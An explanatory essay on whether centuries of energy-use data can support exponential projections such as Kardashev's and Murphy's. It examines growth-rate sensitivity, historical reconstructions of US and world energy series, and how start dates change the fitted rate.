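# Can the historical growth of energy use justify exponential projections into the far future?

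## The projections and the arithmetic behind them

Human energy use has grown for centuries, and rose from about 0.7 trillion watts in 1800 to about 20 trillion in 2024. Since the 1960s, astronomers, physicists and writers on the future have extrapolated this growth hundreds or thousands of years ahead, until humanity would need the entire output of the Sun or the Milky Way. Some meant this as a guess about what will happen, while others wanted to show that the growth has to end. Both groups relied on at most a few centuries of data, which raises the question of whether such a trend can support any claim about the next thousand years.

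### Terms and two formulas

Power is the rate at which energy flows. Its unit is the watt, one joule per second, and a terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. Statistical agencies mostly report energy per year, which must be converted to power. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), a paper on how a civilization's energy use heats its planet, gives world consumption around 1800 as 6,000 terawatt-hours a year. Divided by the 8,766 hours in a year, that is 0.68 TW. Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, uses the same method to get 20.16 TW for 2024. Both figures refer to primary energy, which is energy as people take it from nature (coal, oil, wood, sunlight turned into electricity), before conversion losses.

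The growth rate, r, is the percentage by which power rises each year. If r stays constant, power grows exponentially, and a starting power P becomes P × e^(rt) after t years. The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or roughly 0.69 / r, which is 69 years at 1% and 30 years at 2.3%. Compounding once a year instead of continuously changes these numbers by only a percent or two, which doesn't matter here. Extrapolating also requires choosing a fitting window, which is the years of data used to estimate r, and a horizon, which is the number of years the projection runs past the last observation.

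Almost everything else follows from two formulas. The time it takes to get from today's power P to some higher level L is

t = ln(L/P) / r

Most of the odd behaviour of these projections arises because the two power levels, L and P, are inside a logarithm and the growth rate is not. A tenfold error in L or P moves the date by ln 10 / r, which is 230 years at 1% growth and 100 years at 2.3%, however distant the date was. A twofold error in the rate doubles or halves the entire waiting time.

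The other formula gives the damage that a wrong rate does to the projected level. If the true rate differs from the assumed one by d, and the error persists over a horizon of h years, the projected level is off by a factor of

e^(d × h)

If the assumed growth rate is off by half a percentage point (d = 0.005), the projection is off by a factor of about 1.6 after 100 years, which a planner could tolerate. The factor is 12 after 500 years and about 150 after 1,000 years.

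*Waste Heat and Habitability* puts average growth in the industrial era at roughly 2% a year, but growth from its own figure for 1800 to Gurovich's for 2024 works out at 1.5%. The 2% is a reasonable round number, and it fits recent decades better than the whole period. Half a percentage point is a small discrepancy in this subject, but after a thousand years of growth from 2024, energy use would be about 10^22 watts at 2% and 6.5 × 10^19 watts at 1.5%.

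The sensitivity looks even worse when expressed in dates. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calculates year-on-year growth in world energy production from 1980 to 2007 and projects it forward. Production matches the Sun's output in the year 2873, 3652 or 21272. Those dates require growth of about 3.6%, 1.9% and 0.16% a year, which is what an average with one standard deviation on either side would give. The range exaggerates the uncertainty in the average, because growth in single years varies much more than a 27-year mean does. The asymmetry is real, though, because the time required is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate. Faster growth brings the date forward by about 800 years, while an equal reduction in growth delays it by more than 17,000.

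### Kardashev's 1%

The best-known projection comes from a 1964 paper about radio signals. Nikolai Kardashev, a Soviet radio astronomer, wanted to know how strong a transmission from another civilization would have to be for astronomers on Earth to detect it. Sending one would take far more power than humanity had, so he sorted possible civilizations into three types by their energy use (reproduced in Ćirković 2016, a review of the scale's history). Type I uses about as much power as humanity did at the time, 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II harnesses the output of its star, 4 × 10^26 watts. Type III has energy on the scale of its galaxy, 4 × 10^37 watts.

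Kardashev estimated how far apart these types are in time using only the ratios of their energy use and an assumed growth rate of 1% a year. The Sun's output is 10^14 times the Earth's 1964 consumption. The natural logarithm of 10^14 is 32.2, and dividing by 0.01 gives about 3,200 years. For the galaxy, the ratio is 10^25 and its logarithm is 57.6, which gives about 5,800 years.

Gurovich found two growth rates in Kardashev's 1964 paper. The 1% rate is Kardashev's own long-run assumption, not a fit to data. He chose it to be cautious, and it is the one later writers kept. The other rate, 3 to 4% a year, is a forecast for the following sixty years that Kardashev took from Putnam's *Energy in the Future* (1948), though readers could easily mistake it for a description of past growth.

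Gurovich's fit to world data from 1965 to 2024 gives growth of 2.01% a year, which is between the two projections, and Gurovich concludes that the record falsifies both. That seems fair for the 3 to 4% projection, which covered sixty years. The conclusion is too strong for the 1% projection, because growth can average 1% over 3,200 years even if it runs at 2% for the first sixty.

Kardashev didn't need an accurate growth rate because his subject was other civilizations, some of which might be billions of years older than ours. On that timescale, it hardly matters whether energy use takes 800, 3,200 or 30,000 years to reach a star's output. But he did need growth to continue that long, and the paper gives no figures on whether it would. He called his estimates "unquestionably of no more than a tentative nature".

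The scale has since drifted from its author's definitions. Nielsen (2014), in *What Kardashev Really Said*, complains that commentators routinely describe humanity as short of Type I, when Kardashev had defined Type I as roughly where humanity already stood. The change goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1973 wanted finer steps and proposed Type 1.0 for 10^16 watts, Type 1.1 for 10^17, and so on. That puts Type II at 10^26 watts. As a formula, with P in watts:

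K = (1/10) × log10(P / 10^6)

Sagan rated the civilization of his day at about 0.7. Today's 20 TW corresponds to 0.73, so half a century of growth has raised the rating by a few hundredths. The physicist Michio Kaku later set Type I higher still, at all the sunlight that strikes the planet, or about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. These revisions considerably change the date at which humanity reaches Type I. It passed Kardashev's mark long ago, but at 1% annual growth from today's level it would reach Sagan's in about 620 years and Kaku's in about 900. The date for Type II changes very little, because the difference between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 watts accounts for only 140 years out of more than 3,000.

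### Murphy's 2.3%

In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), on the blog Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy plotted American energy use since 1650, including wood as well as fossil fuels, and found that growth of 2.9% a year fitted the data very well. He then lowered the rate to 2.3% for convenience, because energy use at that rate grows tenfold every century and readers can do the sums in their heads. He applied this rate to world energy use, starting from 12 TW.

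Murphy calculates how long energy use could keep growing under increasingly generous assumptions. Solar panels of 20% efficiency covering all the land on Earth would yield about 7,000 TW, which demand would reach in 275 years. Raising the efficiency to a physically impossible 100% would add 70 years. Covering the oceans too would add another 55, so humanity would use all the sunlight the Earth absorbs in 400 years. Capturing the 30% that is normally reflected into space would add 16 more. Surrounding the Sun with perfect panels would let growth continue for 1,350 years in total. Because demand grows tenfold each century, using all of the galaxy's hundred billion stars would add eleven centuries, for a total of about 2,450 years.

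Kardashev had meanwhile repeated his calculation with a different growth rate, 4%, in a chapter of Kaplan's *Extraterrestrial Civilizations* (1971), a Soviet volume first published in Russian in 1969. The table gives the number of years from each starting point until energy use reaches the level at the head of the column.

| Projection | Rate | Start | Sunlight on Earth | Sun's output | Galaxy's output |
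|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev, 1964 | 1% | 4 TW | – | 3,200 | 5,800 |
| Kardashev in Kaplan | 4% | 4 TW | 240 | 800 | 1,500 |
| Murphy | 2.3% | 12 TW | 400 | 1,350 | 2,450 |

The first two rows have the same author and starting level, and their waiting times differ by a factor of four because their growth rates do.

Murphy's starting level hardly matters, since beginning with the 20 TW of 2024 would shorten every wait in his row by only 22 years. His growth rate is more questionable, because it comes from one country, which began the period as a few colonial settlements. Projecting 2.3% growth backwards from 12 TW in 2011 implies that the world used 0.09 TW in 1800, about a seventh of the actual 0.68 TW. The error would be much larger with the 2.9% that Murphy actually fitted. At 1.5%, the world's average growth rate since 1800, his 400-year wait becomes about 610 years and his 1,350-year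 wait becomes about 2,070.

This would be a serious defect if Murphy were trying to predict when humanity will need a second star, but his declared purpose is to show the absurdity of supposing that growth in energy use can continue. He says at the outset that the assumptions are "deeply flawed", adds that he would enjoy shredding the analysis himself, and expects growth to slow as population levels out.

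### Forecast and reductio

People put the same curve to two quite different uses, and the uses ask different things of the data.

Some treat Kardashev's projection as a forecast. *Black Holes* (2011), a paper on what very advanced civilizations might do, calls the rise in energy use robust and says we can see this without understanding how or why it happens. It then credits Kardashev with having shown that humanity will reach Type II in the year 5164 and Type III in 7764. Those dates are 1964 plus 3,200 and 5,800 years. Kardashev showed what would follow from 1% growth, not that such growth will happen. As Gurovich points out, any exponential eventually crosses any threshold, so the assumed rate fixes the crossing date and nobody can test the date as a prediction.

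A better defence of the forecast would explain why growth should persist. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* describes the work of Andrew Kennedy, who argues that growth recovers from shocks. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people, but the population regained its earlier level by about 1600 and growth resumed. Recessions have also become shorter. The argument has some force, because even a 250-year interruption is a modest delay over 3,000 years. But recovery from shocks is weak evidence against a lasting fall in the growth rate or a ceiling on growth, and over thousands of years these are likelier than shocks to end exponential growth.

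The search for extraterrestrial civilizations requires a weaker assumption. *Xenology*, a book on the scientific study of alien life, cites 3% growth over the last two centuries of human history and asks whether alien energy use would rise exponentially too. *Waste Heat and Habitability* describes a constant growth rate as a common assumption about technological species, and plots 1%, 2% and 3% without choosing between them. Ćirković reads Kardashev's scale in that spirit, as a practical guide to what a search might find. An astronomer who looks for the waste heat of a civilization enclosing its star doesn't have to believe that humanity will ever build such a structure, only that some other civilization may have, and loses only telescope time if none has.

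A forecast about the Earth does not have that margin for error. It needs a rate accurate to a small fraction of a percentage point, and reason to think the rate will hold over the whole horizon. In his introduction to the Soviet volume, Kaplan proposed as a rule of thumb that an extrapolation is good for at most about as long as the period it rests on, and usually for much less. He was thinking of the curves of his own day, some of which had the volume of scientific information becoming infinite around 1980 and the world's population becoming infinite between 2020 and 2030. He was certain that neither would happen. Kaplan did not derive the rule from anything in particular, but it is a reasonable place to start, and both projections far exceed the limit it sets. Murphy extrapolates 2,450 years from a 360-year fitting window, and Kardashev extrapolates 5,800 years without a fitting window.

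Murphy can break the rule because his argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes a claim in order to derive something impossible from it. If energy use grew by a fixed percentage forever, humanity would within some calculable time use more power than the Sun produces. That cannot happen on Earth, because a planet giving off that much heat would have a surface hotter than the Sun's. The growth rate therefore has to fall before then.

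This kind of argument needs much less support from the data. Murphy adopts his opponent's premise, so he need not believe it or show that history supports it. The growth rate doesn't have to be right either. Energy use would reach the Sun's output in 1,350 years at 2.3% growth, in about 3,100 at 1%, and in about 31,000 at 0.1%. All three dates are finite, which is enough to refute the claim that growth can continue for ever. An error in the rate that would ruin a forecast only changes the date by which growth must stop. The American data are needed only to show that people might actually hold the premise. Murphy says that governments and organizations everywhere plan on the expectation that the trend will continue. That is probably true, but their plans normally cover decades, and his calculation doesn't reveal a problem with growth over that period.

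The conclusion therefore gives only a latest possible date for the end of exponential growth, which might end sooner, for example in 2050. It also applies only to growth by a constant percentage, so Murphy's claim that continued growth in energy use "becomes physically impossible within conceivable timeframes" is too strong. Gurovich finds that a straight line, rising by 0.24 TW every year, fits the data since 1965 as well as an exponential does. At that rate, energy use would take about half a million years to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Murphy also argues that all economic growth must end, but this requires a separate premise about how much energy a unit of output needs, which he leaves for another post.

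Showing that exponential growth leads to absurd results also does not establish what will replace it. Kardashev drew nearly the same absurdities from 4% growth as Murphy did from 2.3%, and he too concluded that exponential growth is "a transient phase", with perhaps a thousand years left. But while Murphy concluded that growth would end, Kardashev expected it to continue in space, where limits on power use on Earth would push industry within 100 to 200 years. Energy use there would rise more slowly than exponentially, because even a civilization spreading at the speed of light takes in new matter only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed.

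## How the historical energy series were built

Murphy's fitting window starts in 1650, when nobody was recording how much wood the American colonists burned. World energy series usually start in 1800, when most of the world had no records either. Historians have filled these gaps largely by multiplying population by a guess at how much each person burned, and these guesses cover much of a long fitting window. They differ enough to change the growth rate by half a percentage point, and an error of that size makes a thousand-year projection unreliable.

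### The United States since 1635

The longest American series is a one-page table, *Estimated Primary Energy Consumption in the United States, Selected Years, 1635-1945*, published by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. The table uses quadrillion British thermal units, or quads, and one quad a year equals a steady flow of 0.033 TW. It gives a figure for every tenth year up to 1845 and every fifth year from then until 1945. Annual data begin in 1949.

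Up to 1845 the series consists of wood alone. The figures come from *Fuel Wood Used in the United States 1630–1930*, a 1942 Department of Agriculture circular. In it, Reynolds and Pierson estimated how many cords (stacks of 128 cubic feet) Americans burned in each decade. The EIA converted these at 20 million Btu per cord and assigned each decade's yearly average to the decade's fifth year. Reynolds and Pierson had no statistics to work from, because people didn't keep records of a fuel that was "about as plentiful as air." According to the French Encyclopédie de l'énergie, which has reviewed the sources for most of the long series, such estimates rest on what is known about climate, housing, the supply of wood and the spread of stoves.

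The series starts with a total below 0.0005 quads for 1635, followed by 0.001 for 1645 and 0.002 for 1655. The last two figures show a doubling in ten years, or growth of 7% a year, but rounding alone would allow any rate from zero to 16%. The usual way to estimate a constant growth rate is to fit a straight line to the logarithms, and an ordinary fit gives these early entries as much weight as the ones for the 1940s.

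For 1850 onward, the EIA relies on *Energy in the American Economy, 1850–1975* by Sam Schurr and Bruce Netschert, which adds coal and later oil, gas and hydropower. The coal data start in 1850, at 0.219 quads, although Americans had already burned coal for decades. The amount of earlier coal left out is small, since the Encyclopédie's figure for North American coal in 1840 is about 3% of its figure for wood.

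Wood is a bigger problem, and it remains one after 1850. Palmer Putnam's *Energy in the Future* (published in 1953, not 1948), from which Kardashev took his 3 to 4% forecast, drew on the same circular as Schurr and Netschert. Yet Putnam estimated 2.8 quads of wood for 1850 and 2.9 for 1900, while they estimated 2.1 and 2.0. The two books therefore disagree on whether American wood use rose or fell between 1850 and 1900. Putnam may have included some plant waste. The Encyclopédie also notes that his cord is twice the size of Schurr's.

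The first 150 years of the series predate the United States, so the EIA had to infer from its sources what territory the figures covered. It explains in the 2024 edition of the table that the estimates generally follow settlement. The wood series begins with twelve of the thirteen original colonies (all but Georgia), plus Maine, Vermont and the future District of Columbia. By 1810 it includes all 48 contiguous states, a century before the last of them joined the union. Some of the growth in the series therefore comes from counting a larger area.

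The EIA does not mention Native Americans, and its figures are too low to include them. Putnam estimated that Americans in 1800 burned wood at a rate of about 3,700 watts each. At that rate, the EIA's total for 1635 would have supplied fewer than 4,500 people. A series that included everyone living in the territory would start much higher and grow more slowly.

The series also leaves out water mills, sailing ships, whale oil and horses because, according to the EIA's *The 250-year history of U.S. energy consumption* (2026), nobody has good figures for them. It doesn't count food either. How much these omissions matter depends partly on whether one counts the work animals do or the feed they eat. Putnam put animal energy at 1.4% of American consumption in 1850, apparently counting the work. Malanima (2022), in *World Energy Consumption*, a database that begins in 1820, instead counts working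 animals' fodder, as one would count an engine's fuel. By this method, fodder in Western Europe comes to about 117 watts per person in 1815. Food adds about 120 watts in 1820, and firewood accounts for 267. Counting food and fodder would nearly double the non-coal part of the early total but add very little to a modern one, so it would lower the growth rate.

The figures since 1949 differ in quality from the earlier ones because they come from regular statistics. The EIA's latest total is 96 quads for 2025, or 3.2 TW. That is 2% more than in 2024 but less than the record of 99 quads in 2007.

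### The world since 1800

The most accessible world series is at Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics, and it joins two sources. Ritchie (2021) explains in *How have the world's energy sources changed over the last two centuries?* that the data before 1965 are estimates by Vaclav Smil, who writes on the history of energy. The data from 1965 onward come from the Statistical Review of World Energy, formerly published by BP and now by the Energy Institute. Smil's part has one figure per decade and the Review has one per year, so an unweighted line fitted to all the points mostly reflects the last sixty years.

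The two sources also count different things. Smil includes traditional biomass (fuelwood, charcoal, crop residues and dung). The Review covers only commercially traded fuels, which leaves out fuel that villagers gather for themselves. Our World in Data's *Direct primary energy from traditional biomass* (2025) fills this gap by continuing Smil's biomass figures past 1965 alongside the Review's data. Smil's estimates stop in 2015, and Our World in Data repeats the 2015 figure for every year since. The newest version of the total, Our World in Data's *Energy mix* (2026), runs to 2025. It uses Smil's data before 1965 but defines energy supply as commercially traded fuels only, so anyone measuring growth across 1965 should check whether the figures include biomass both before and after that year.

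Other collections have the same problem. *National Energy Accounts*, a set of country series hosted at Harvard, warns that firewood sometimes disappears from its later totals even where international agencies report it.

Biomass was still a large share of world energy when the sources change. In the International Energy Agency's *Key World Energy Statistics 2021*, biofuels and waste make up 10% of world energy production in 1973. In the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's world series, which Patrice Ramain compiled at Grenoble, biomass makes up 18% of the total in 1960 and 12% in 1970. World energy use in this series rises from 4.4 to 6.9 TW over the decade, or 4.5% a year. If the series stopped counting biomass halfway through the decade, the 1970 total would be 6.0 TW and growth would appear to be 3.1% a year.

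Leaving biomass out altogether has the opposite effect. Coal started from almost nothing and partly replaced wood, so a series that counts only commercial fuels grows faster than total energy use did. Putnam's world figures for 1860 to 1947 grow by 3.3% a year without biomass and by 2.0% with it.

### Rival reconstructions

The United Nations has published annual figures for commercial energy in every country since 1950. For earlier years, the only compilation of consumption that includes all countries is by Joel Darmstadter and colleagues. It covers 1925, 1929, 1933, 1937 and 1938, and excludes biomass. Figures for years before 1925 are reconstructions from whichever countries kept records.

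The table compares the reconstructions in terawatts. Its figure for Malanima is his estimate of fuelwood use per head multiplied by the Encyclopédie's world population of 976 million for 1820. *Global biofuel use, 1850-2000* (Fernandes, Trautmann and colleagues, 2007) estimates that the world burned about a billion tonnes of biofuel in 1850. The table's figure for this estimate uses the 3,000 kilocalories per kilogram that Malanima assumes for wood.

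| Year | What is counted | Encyclopédie | Rival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | All energy | 0.40 | 0.68 (*Waste Heat and Habitability*) |
| 1820 | Biomass | 0.47 | 0.26 (Malanima) |
| 1850 | Biomass | 0.58 | 0.40 (Fernandes and colleagues) |
| 1860 | All energy | 0.72 | 0.46 (Putnam) |
| 1950 | All energy | 2.86 | 2.95 (Putnam) |

By 1950 the estimates agree to within 3%. In the nineteenth century the higher figure exceeds the lower one by between 45% and 80%, and the Encyclopédie is sometimes above its rival and sometimes below. (Smil's biomass figures can be checked against those of Fernandes and colleagues from 1900 onwards. Resilience's *World energy consumption* makes that comparison and finds the main differences after 2000.)

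Nearly all of the disagreement is about biomass. Historians have only rough population figures and know even less about how much wood each person used. For Asia, where two-thirds of humanity lived, the Encyclopédie assumes about 330 watts per person throughout the nineteenth century, while Malanima assumes about 210. This difference accounts for nearly half of the gap in 1820. The population estimates are also uncertain. The Encyclopédie gives Africa 70 million people in 1800 but notes that the most recent estimates are nearer 107 million. For China around 1812 to 1820, the estimates in its sources range from 260 to 381 million.

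Careful estimates can differ widely even for a country with good archives, such as France. Putnam's figure for French wood use in 1850 is about a quarter of the one Alain Corroyer later derived from historians' work.

The evidence doesn't settle whether Putnam's or the Encyclopédie's world total for 1860 is right. Putnam's looks like the weakest number in the table. He had annual series for eight countries, but China was not among them, and the series for Japan, India, France and Argentina begin after 1860. He added a sixth to represent the rest of the world, and called everything outside the countries with long statistical records "indeterminate and speculative". However, applying Malanima's rate of wood use for 1860 to the Encyclopédie's population and adding the Encyclopédie's coal gives 0.47 TW, almost exactly Putnam's total. Malanima's figures for most of the world come from Fernandes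 and colleagues, so Malanima and Fernandes are not independent sources.

The choice of estimates affects the growth rate used for extrapolation. Putnam's figures for 1860 and 1950 imply that world energy use grew by 2.1% a year, while the Encyclopédie's imply 1.5%. Starting from 0.40 TW in 1800 instead of 0.68 TW raises average annual growth up to 2024 from 1.5% to 1.7%.

Biomass is still hard to measure. Malanima finds that the fuelwood statistics of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization are 17% lower than the estimates of Fernandes and colleagues for 1961 and 30% lower for 2000. But by 2000 biomass was 12% of the Encyclopédie's world total, so a 30% error in biomass changes the total by less than 4%. In 1800 it was 98%, so the same error changes the total by almost 30%. Malanima defends the guesswork by citing A. Robinson's 1948 remark that zero is no closer to the truth than a reasonable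 guess. That is a good reason to include biomass, but it doesn't make the growth rate more certain.

### How to count electricity

Modern data have a different ambiguity, which is how to count electricity generated without fuel. A coal plant turns about a third of the energy in its fuel into electricity, and statisticians count all of the fuel as primary energy. A solar panel uses no fuel, so they have to decide what to count. The direct method counts the electricity delivered. The substitution method counts the fossil fuel that would have produced the same electricity, calculated by dividing the electricity by the efficiency of a typical fossil plant. In Ritchie's (2021) example, from *What's the difference between direct and substituted primary energy?*, 100 terawatt-hours of solar electricity count as 250 at an efficiency of 40%.

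The Energy Institute no longer uses the substitution method. *How primary energy is measured has changed across our charts* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) describes its replacement, the physical energy content method. This matches the direct method for solar, wind and hydropower but counts the heat from a nuclear reactor as primary energy. The table shows how many terawatt-hours of primary energy each method assigns to 100 terawatt-hours of electricity.

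| Source | Direct | Substitution | Physical energy content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Solar, wind or hydropower | 100 | 250 | 100 |
| Nuclear | 100 | 250 | 300 |

The choice of method hardly matters for old data, because the world made so little electricity without fossil fuels. The Encyclopédie uses the direct method. Multiplying its figures for non-fossil electricity by 2.5 raises the world total by under 3% in 1960 and by about 7.5% in 2000. The World Energy Council's total for 2000 is 16% higher than the Encyclopédie's. The Encyclopédie attributes most of this gap to differences in how the two count electricity, but multiplying by 2.5 closes only about half of it.

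The effect grows with the share of renewables, and in the United States it is now big enough to reverse the trend. The EIA used substitution for renewable electricity until September 2023, when it switched to counting each kilowatt-hour as the 3,412 Btu it contains. The EIA's *Alternative Measures for the Energy Content of Noncombustible Renewables* (2024) explains that international standards recommend the new method and that comparing renewables with fossil plants becomes less meaningful as renewables supply more of the power. The agency applied the new method to all years in its main tables. The Congressional Research Service's *How Is Primary Energy Defined and Used?* (2024) compares the methods for 2022. The renewables it covers count as 8.2 quads under substitution and 3.3 quads under the new method.

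American energy use rose slightly over two decades when calculated by the old method, from 98.8 quads in 2000, according to DataHub's *US Primary Energy Consumption 1635–2000*, to 100.4 in 2022, as ESG Review reported. The same physical energy use fell slightly, from about 96.7 quads to about 95.4, when calculated by the new method.

The choice between the direct and substitution methods will affect extrapolations more as time goes on. When a country replaces a coal plant with solar panels that deliver the same electricity, its primary energy falls by two-thirds of the energy in the plant's fuel under the direct method and by much less under substitution. A slowdown in the direct series may therefore come partly from the change of energy source. Both methods are valid, but a growth rate from one should not be applied to a starting level from the other. Gurovich's final figure, 20.16 TW for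 2024, uses the direct method.

Putnam had a more basic objection. He thought growth in primary energy was misleading because people want heat and motion, not fuel, and the share of fuel that becomes useful energy had changed. He estimated that between 1860 and 1950 this share rose from 10.5% to 22% worldwide, and from 8% to 30% in the United States, where central heating replaced open fires. In Russia it fell from 35% to 23%, because the big tiled stoves of 1860 were already efficient and industry was less so. By his figures, useful energy worldwide grew by 2.9% a year while primary energy grew by 2.1%.

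### Before 1800

A few countries have figures from before 1800. William Humphrey and Joe Stanislaw traced British consumption of commercial fuels back to 1700 and found that it rose from about 2.8 to 10 gigawatts (thousandths of a terawatt) by 1800. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson later put the 1800 figure at 12 gigawatts. Both series leave out firewood, which coal was replacing, so neither measures total energy use. A French series starts in 1787, but estimates of how much wood France burned over the next decade or so range from 8.6 to 14 gigawatts.

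The only way to estimate earlier energy use for the world as a whole is to multiply population by an assumed use per person. Food is easy to estimate, since people can't live on much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day, or about 100 watts, and few eat twice that. Fuel is much less certain. Even for the early nineteenth century, estimates range from about 270 watts per person, based on Malanima's figures for wood, to about 760, if the 0.68 TW figure for 1800 is right. Malanima considers it plausible that wood use per person was stable over long periods before the shift to coal, and holds it constant from 1820 to 1850 for every region except Western Europe and North America.

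If energy use per person is assumed to be constant, total energy use grows at exactly the same rate as population. An energy series extended back to the year 1000 in this way is the population series multiplied by a constant, so fitting a growth rate to it gives no new information about energy.

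## How the growth rate changes with the start date

Even if every figure in these series were exact, the growth rate would still depend on the years chosen. American energy use has grown by 2.9% a year since 1655 and by 0.5% a year since 1973, and it has fallen slightly since 2000. Projected over 500 years, these rates give vastly different levels of energy use.

### The United States

The simplest growth rate needs only the first and last figures in the fitting window. If the window is n years long,

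r = ln(last / first) / n

The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2010* puts U.S. energy use in 1655 at 0.002 quads. The agency's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026) gives 95.473 quads for 2025, slightly less than the 96 the agency published in June. The 2025 figure is about 47,700 times the 1655 figure. Dividing the natural logarithm of that ratio, 10.77, by 370 years gives a growth rate of 2.91% a year. Murphy got 2.9% from much the same data by fitting a line through all the points instead of using just two.

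The same calculation works for the other start dates, except that the current tables have no row for 1973. DataHub gives 75.7 quads for that year, but under the older accounting, which counted renewable electricity by substitution. The older totals exceed the current ones by about 1.8 quads in 1970 and 2.1 in 2000, so 73.8 quads is a fair estimate for 1973. The oldest hydropower figures may have a similar problem, but dropping hydropower from the 1900 total altogether would change the growth rate by only 0.02 percentage points.

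The table runs each rate forward from 2025. The columns for 100 and 500 years show energy use as a multiple of today's.

| Start | Quads at start | Growth per year | After 100 years | After 500 years | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1655 | 0.002 | 2.91% | 18 | 2.1 million | 237 |
| 1850 | 2.357 | 2.12% | 8.3 | 39,000 | 327 |
| 1900 | 9.587 | 1.84% | 6.3 | 9,800 | 376 |
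| 1950 | 33.5 | 1.40% | 4.0 | 1,070 | 495 |
| 1973 | 73.8 | 0.50% | 1.6 | 12 | 1,395 |
| 2000 | 96.7 | −0.05% | 0.95 | 0.78 | never |

If US energy use grew until 2525 at the rate measured from 1655, it would reach nearly 40 times all the sunlight that strikes the Earth. At the rate measured from 1973, it would reach 38 TW, about twice what the whole world uses now. At the rate measured from 2000, it would be lower than it is today.

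Poor early data does not explain why the growth rate changes with the start date, because measurement errors at either end of a long window have little effect on the average rate. The 1655 figure is so heavily rounded that the true value could be anywhere from 0.0015 to 0.0025 quads, but over 370 years that range only moves the growth rate between 2.85% and 2.99%. Even a twofold error in the 1655 figure would shift the rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

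The 2.9% average growth rate since 1655 combines periods in which energy use grew for different reasons. About two-thirds of the growth, measured in logarithms, happened before 1850, when wood use was rising mainly because settlers were spreading across a continent. Projecting 2.9% into the future mostly assumes that this kind of growth will continue.

### The world

A world series takes more work to assemble because the best available starting point, the Encyclopédie de l'énergie's *World energy consumption 1800-2000*, stops in 2000. It is the best because it includes biomass in every decade. For 2024, Penn State's *Global Energy Consumption* gives about 186,000 terawatt-hours, or an average of 21.2 TW, from a chart that also goes back to 1800 and includes biomass. This is more than the 20 TW in earlier calculations, apparently because the chart uses the substitution method, which counts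 non-fossil electricity as the amount of fossil fuel needed to generate it.

The Encyclopédie counts electricity directly, so the table below multiplies its electricity figures by 2.5 to make the start and end figures comparable. The 1965 figure is interpolated between 1960 and 1970, assuming steady percentage growth.

The table also has a window that starts in the year 1000. Its starting value for energy use is a common population estimate, roughly 300 million, multiplied by the Encyclopédie's average energy use per person in 1820, about 495 watts.

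| Start | TW at start | Growth per year | After 100 years | After 500 years | Years to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.15 | 0.48% | 1.6 | 11 | 1,425 |
| 1800 | 0.40 | 1.77% | 5.9 | 6,900 | 391 |
| 1900 | 1.45 | 2.16% | 8.7 | 50,000 | 319 |
| 1950 | 2.92 | 2.68% | 15 | 660,000 | 258 |
| 1965 | 5.67 | 2.24% | 9.4 | 72,000 | 309 |
| 2000 | 13.2 | 1.98% | 7.3 | 20,000 | 349 |

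Some of these rates are less certain than their decimals suggest, and not only because of the doubt about 1800. The 2000 row combines two sources over only 24 years, so a mismatch between them affects the rate more than it would over a longer period. Starting from the World Energy Council's higher total for 2000 gives 1.7%, which would multiply energy use by about 4,200 in 500 years, not 20,000. A line fitted to all the years since 1965, like Gurovich's, gives 2.0%, partly because it gives less weight to the rapid growth of the first few years.

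Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* provides a rough check on the postwar figure. It reports that energy use has grown sixfold since the first Statistical Review, 75 annual editions ago. That is 2.4% a year, slower than the 2.7% in the table but faster than the averages since 1800 or 1900.

Whether biomass is counted matters most over long periods. Excluding it from both the start and end figures raises the growth rate since 1965 from 2.2% to 2.4%, and the rate since 1800 from 1.8% to 3.4%. According to Our World in Data's *Traditional biomass as a share of primary energy (including traditional biomass)* (2026), the newest world series excludes biomass before 1965 as well as after, to avoid a jump where its two sources meet. A growth rate calculated from that series since 1800 therefore describes only commercial fuels.

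### Why later starts lower one rate and raise the other

Moving the start date from 1800 to 1950 raises the world's growth rate by nearly a percentage point. In the United States, moving it from 1850 to 1950 lowers the rate by 0.7 points. The reason is that the growth rate of a long window is just an average of the rates within it, weighted by time. If a window consists of n₁ years of growth at r₁ followed by n₂ years at r₂, then

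r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

A later start date leaves the earliest years out of the average growth rate. The average falls if energy use grew faster in those years than in the rest of the record, and rises if it grew more slowly.

| Period | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 (US from 1805) | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| 1850–1900 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1970 | 3.4% | 4.4% |
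| 1970–2000 | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Since 2000 | −0.05% | 2.0% |

Growth in American energy use was fast until about 1970 and then slowed sharply, so a later start date nearly always lowers the average growth rate. World growth was slow until 1950, so moving the start date later raises the average until the start date reaches the postwar boom. After that, each later start leaves out more of the boom, and the average falls.

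This is awkward for the common-sense rule that a longer window is safer. For the United States, the longest window gives the fastest growth in the table. For the world it gives the slowest. Going back before 1800 makes the disagreement worse, since it takes the American rate up to 2.9% and the world rate down to 0.5%. (The medieval window mostly measures population growth.)

The opposite rule, that recent data are more relevant, has the same problem. It gives zero growth for the United States and about 2% for the world. Both rates may be right for now, but they can't both hold for long. If a country that uses a seventh of the world's energy kept its demand flat while world demand grew at 2%, its share would fall to about one part in 170,000 after 500 years.

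### Moving the end date

The end date also affects the conclusions, but it gets less attention than the start date because using the latest available data seems the obvious choice. Someone who did that in 1973 would have drawn different conclusions from someone doing it today. The table gives American growth rates for three end dates.

| Start | To 1973 | To 2000 | To 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1655 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
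| 1850 | 2.8% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| 1900 | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 1.4% |

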